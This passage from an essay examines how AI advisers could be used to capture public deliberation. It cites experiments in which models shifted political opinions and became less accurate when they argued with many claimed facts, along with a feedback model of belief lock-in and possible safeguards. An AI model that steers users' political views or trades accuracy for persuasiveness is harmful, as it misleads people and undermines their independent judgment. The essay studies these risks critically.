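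The constitution also tells Claude to prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight, in case training has given it bad values. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also leaves Anthropic, the main overseer, with a great deal of control. Anthropic wrote the document, interprets it and can revise it. Pope Leo's complaint that the public has no say in choosing an AI's values therefore still applies.

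### How far AI can move opinions

Steering matters only if people respond to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) describes an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 16 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

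The experiments also suggest that this power would lie more with whoever controls a model's later training than with whoever has the most computing power. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of facts, or apparent facts, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this strategy, 62 percent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

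AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues in advance, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After further coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

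These results come from paid volunteers who agreed to talk about politics. Outside experiments, only 8 percent of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, according to Сизов. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that 13 percent of eligible British voters sought political information from a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election. The studies also measured opinions about policies, which may be easier to change than people's deepest values. Still, if citizens are already deliberating with an adviser the captor controls, the captor doesn't need to bring up politics.

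Persuasion by facts is also hard to tell apart from honest help. An adviser that gives 20 true facts for the first-possession rule and none against it would pass any check of its individual claims.

### Deliberation under competition

Wei Dai thinks manipulation has a lasting advantage over defense. An AI trying to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but an AI defending those values has to tell manipulation from useful argument, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. People who are certain of simple values can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. People who are unsure and want to learn can't do this, which gives an advantage to those who least want to reflect. Dai also fears that even an AI trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

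Paul Christiano suggests a partial solution in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Trustworthy AI systems would earn money for people and protect them, while people took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. If the AI systems did their jobs well, the conclusions people reached would not depend much on who was winning the competition.

Christiano accepts that persuasion is a weak point in this plan. People have to talk to one another to deliberate well, and any conversation can be used to manipulate someone. Groups could think separately for a long time, but they might not trust each other when they met again. In the discussion, one participant worried that isolated groups would often go permanently wrong, and another saw little evidence for this. Christiano also expects any version of the plan to benefit some people at others' expense. For example, it would disadvantage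 those who can afford the most advertising. This concession from a supporter implies that even protecting deliberation is not good on every view.

### Feedback between models and users

Opinions can also become entrenched even if no one has taken control of the tools. A model learns from what its users say and then repeats their opinions to them. If users treat this repetition as independent evidence, they grow more confident, and the model then learns from their more confident statements.

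Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, and the users don't talk to each other. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ compared with its own evidence, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually finds the true value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

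and that nobody does if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in a false belief.

The AI would presumably give each user less weight as the number of users grew, so this is less alarming than it looks for a model with hundreds of millions of users. If the AI's weights for all users add up to 1, the product exceeds 1 only when people trust the AI more than themselves. The previous section's experiments on deference suggest that some people might, but not that most do.

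Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people who consulted an authority that secretly based its answers on their own opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions moved toward one extreme. The researchers also analyzed real ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users. After each of three model updates, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the declines may reflect changes in what people used ChatGPT for.

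If the feedback loop exists, it would help anyone who took control of the model, because they could bias it once and leave its users to reinforce the bias.

Advanced AI could then make the result last, as in MacAskill's example of a government that has an AI enforce its constitution and checks it against stored copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument shows that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, but it means that a captor might need to control a deliberation only once.

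### Capture is good for the captor

The opening model shows how this affects the claim that reflection is good on every view. Suppose a captor's view has 10 percent of the influence, and reflection raises the rate at which everyone achieves their aims from 0.4 to 0.8. For simplicity, delay and harm are zero, and open reflection doesn't change each view's share of influence.

| | No reflection | Open reflection | Captured reflection |
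|---|---|---|---|
| Captor's share of influence | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Value by the captor's view | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Combined value by everyone else's views | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Open reflection is better than none for everyone, but captured reflection is better than none only for the captor. The captor does far better with captured reflection than with open reflection, so no single set of conditions is best on every view. If "reflection" includes captured reflection, the claim that better reflection is good on every moral view is false for everyone except the captor. If it covers only open reflection, the claim may be true compared with no reflection, but the safeguards that keep reflection open are a loss for anyone who could otherwise have captured it.

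Some people who could capture these tools would not want to. Someone who wants whatever is truly good, but is unsure what that is, would lose the chance to be corrected if they steered everyone toward their current opinion. Others think manipulating people is wrong, whatever the result. Capture mainly appeals to people who want a particular outcome or feel certain they are right, and both kinds exist.

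### Possible safeguards

The most obvious protection is to have several companies offer models, so that people can compare the answers and no single owner controls the debate. But rival models can lean the same way. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI descriptions of imaginary Japanese voters, and all five steered left-leaning voters to the same party. A model may partly be following whatever it can read online. Stanford APARC, a research center on the Asia-Pacific region, quotes Miyazaki and Hall's warning about a model that treats the Japanese Communist Party's own newspaper as ordinary news. Rival companies may also yield to the same political pressure. An opinion piece in The New Republic points out that Meta advertised the political lean of its Llama 4 model as "comparable to Grok".

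Even when rival AI systems differ, people may choose the one whose answers match their views. If Republicans consult only Grok and Democrats only ChatGPT, they could end up in two confident camps, like the simulated crowds that preferred like-minded partners.

Published principles let outsiders notice when a model departs from them. But companies can publish selectively or carelessly. xAI blamed the July outburst partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison found no such line in the prompts the company had published. Even a complete set of principles would reveal little about the training data.

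Outside testers can measure what a model does, and developers could add tests for political bias to the tests of epistemic virtue that Forethought proposes. But it is hard to decide what counts as unbiased. When Vetto, a testing company, scored models on staying neutral through long conversations, an earlier version of Grok came first with 72 percent and a Gemini model came last with 30 percent. Convovo's election results alone would have suggested that Grok would do badly. Vetto warns that the judges may have political biases of their own, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that neutrality has no widely accepted definition. Whoever chooses the test therefore gains some of the power it was meant to limit.

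A fourth approach is to spread power so that nobody controls enough of the process to capture it. Different bodies could train the adviser, write the questions and choose the participants. They could also fix the closing date in advance, which would stop the official from waiting for a favorable month but might end the debate too early. Wide access to the technology itself would make capture by one party less likely, but it would also make ordinary manipulation more common, because more people could misuse it. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after the researchers taught it to choose its most convincing replies.

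The four safeguards work better together, since rivals have a motive to expose each other, and published principles give testers something to check. But all four depend on investigators who have money, legal freedom and independence from whoever has captured the deliberation. If a government has captured it, the government can usually prevent such an investigation.

### When no process is better

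In the table's example, everyone except the captor gets 0.36 without reflection, 0.72 if it is open and 0.24 if someone captures it. They should go ahead with reflection as long as the chance of capture is below 75 percent. The limit is this high because the example makes reflection very useful and the captor fairly harmless. If reflection raises the rate of success only from 0.4 to 0.5, the limit falls to 30 percent. If it raises the rate to 0.8 but the captor also does harm worth 0.3 by other people's standards, the limit is about 46 percent.

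A captured deliberation can be worse than a decree with the same content, because people who think they reached a conclusion freely have less reason to resist it or look for mistakes. But canceling the deliberation would still leave people reading newspapers, listening to politicians and talking to chatbots that someone controls, so a somewhat biased public debate may be better than what they already have.

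How much risk of capture is acceptable depends on whether people can undo the result. Citizens who adopt the first-possession rule for 20 years may discover what the official did and repeal it, but if they adopt it permanently, settlers may claim the stars before anyone finds out. So a process with a substantial risk of capture can be good enough to advise a government or set a temporary policy, but still too dangerous for an irreversible decision.

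People also have to estimate the chance of capture, and they may ask the same adviser for help. They would need evidence the adviser's operators can't alter, such as copies of older models, records of earlier instructions, and the opinions of people who never used the adviser.
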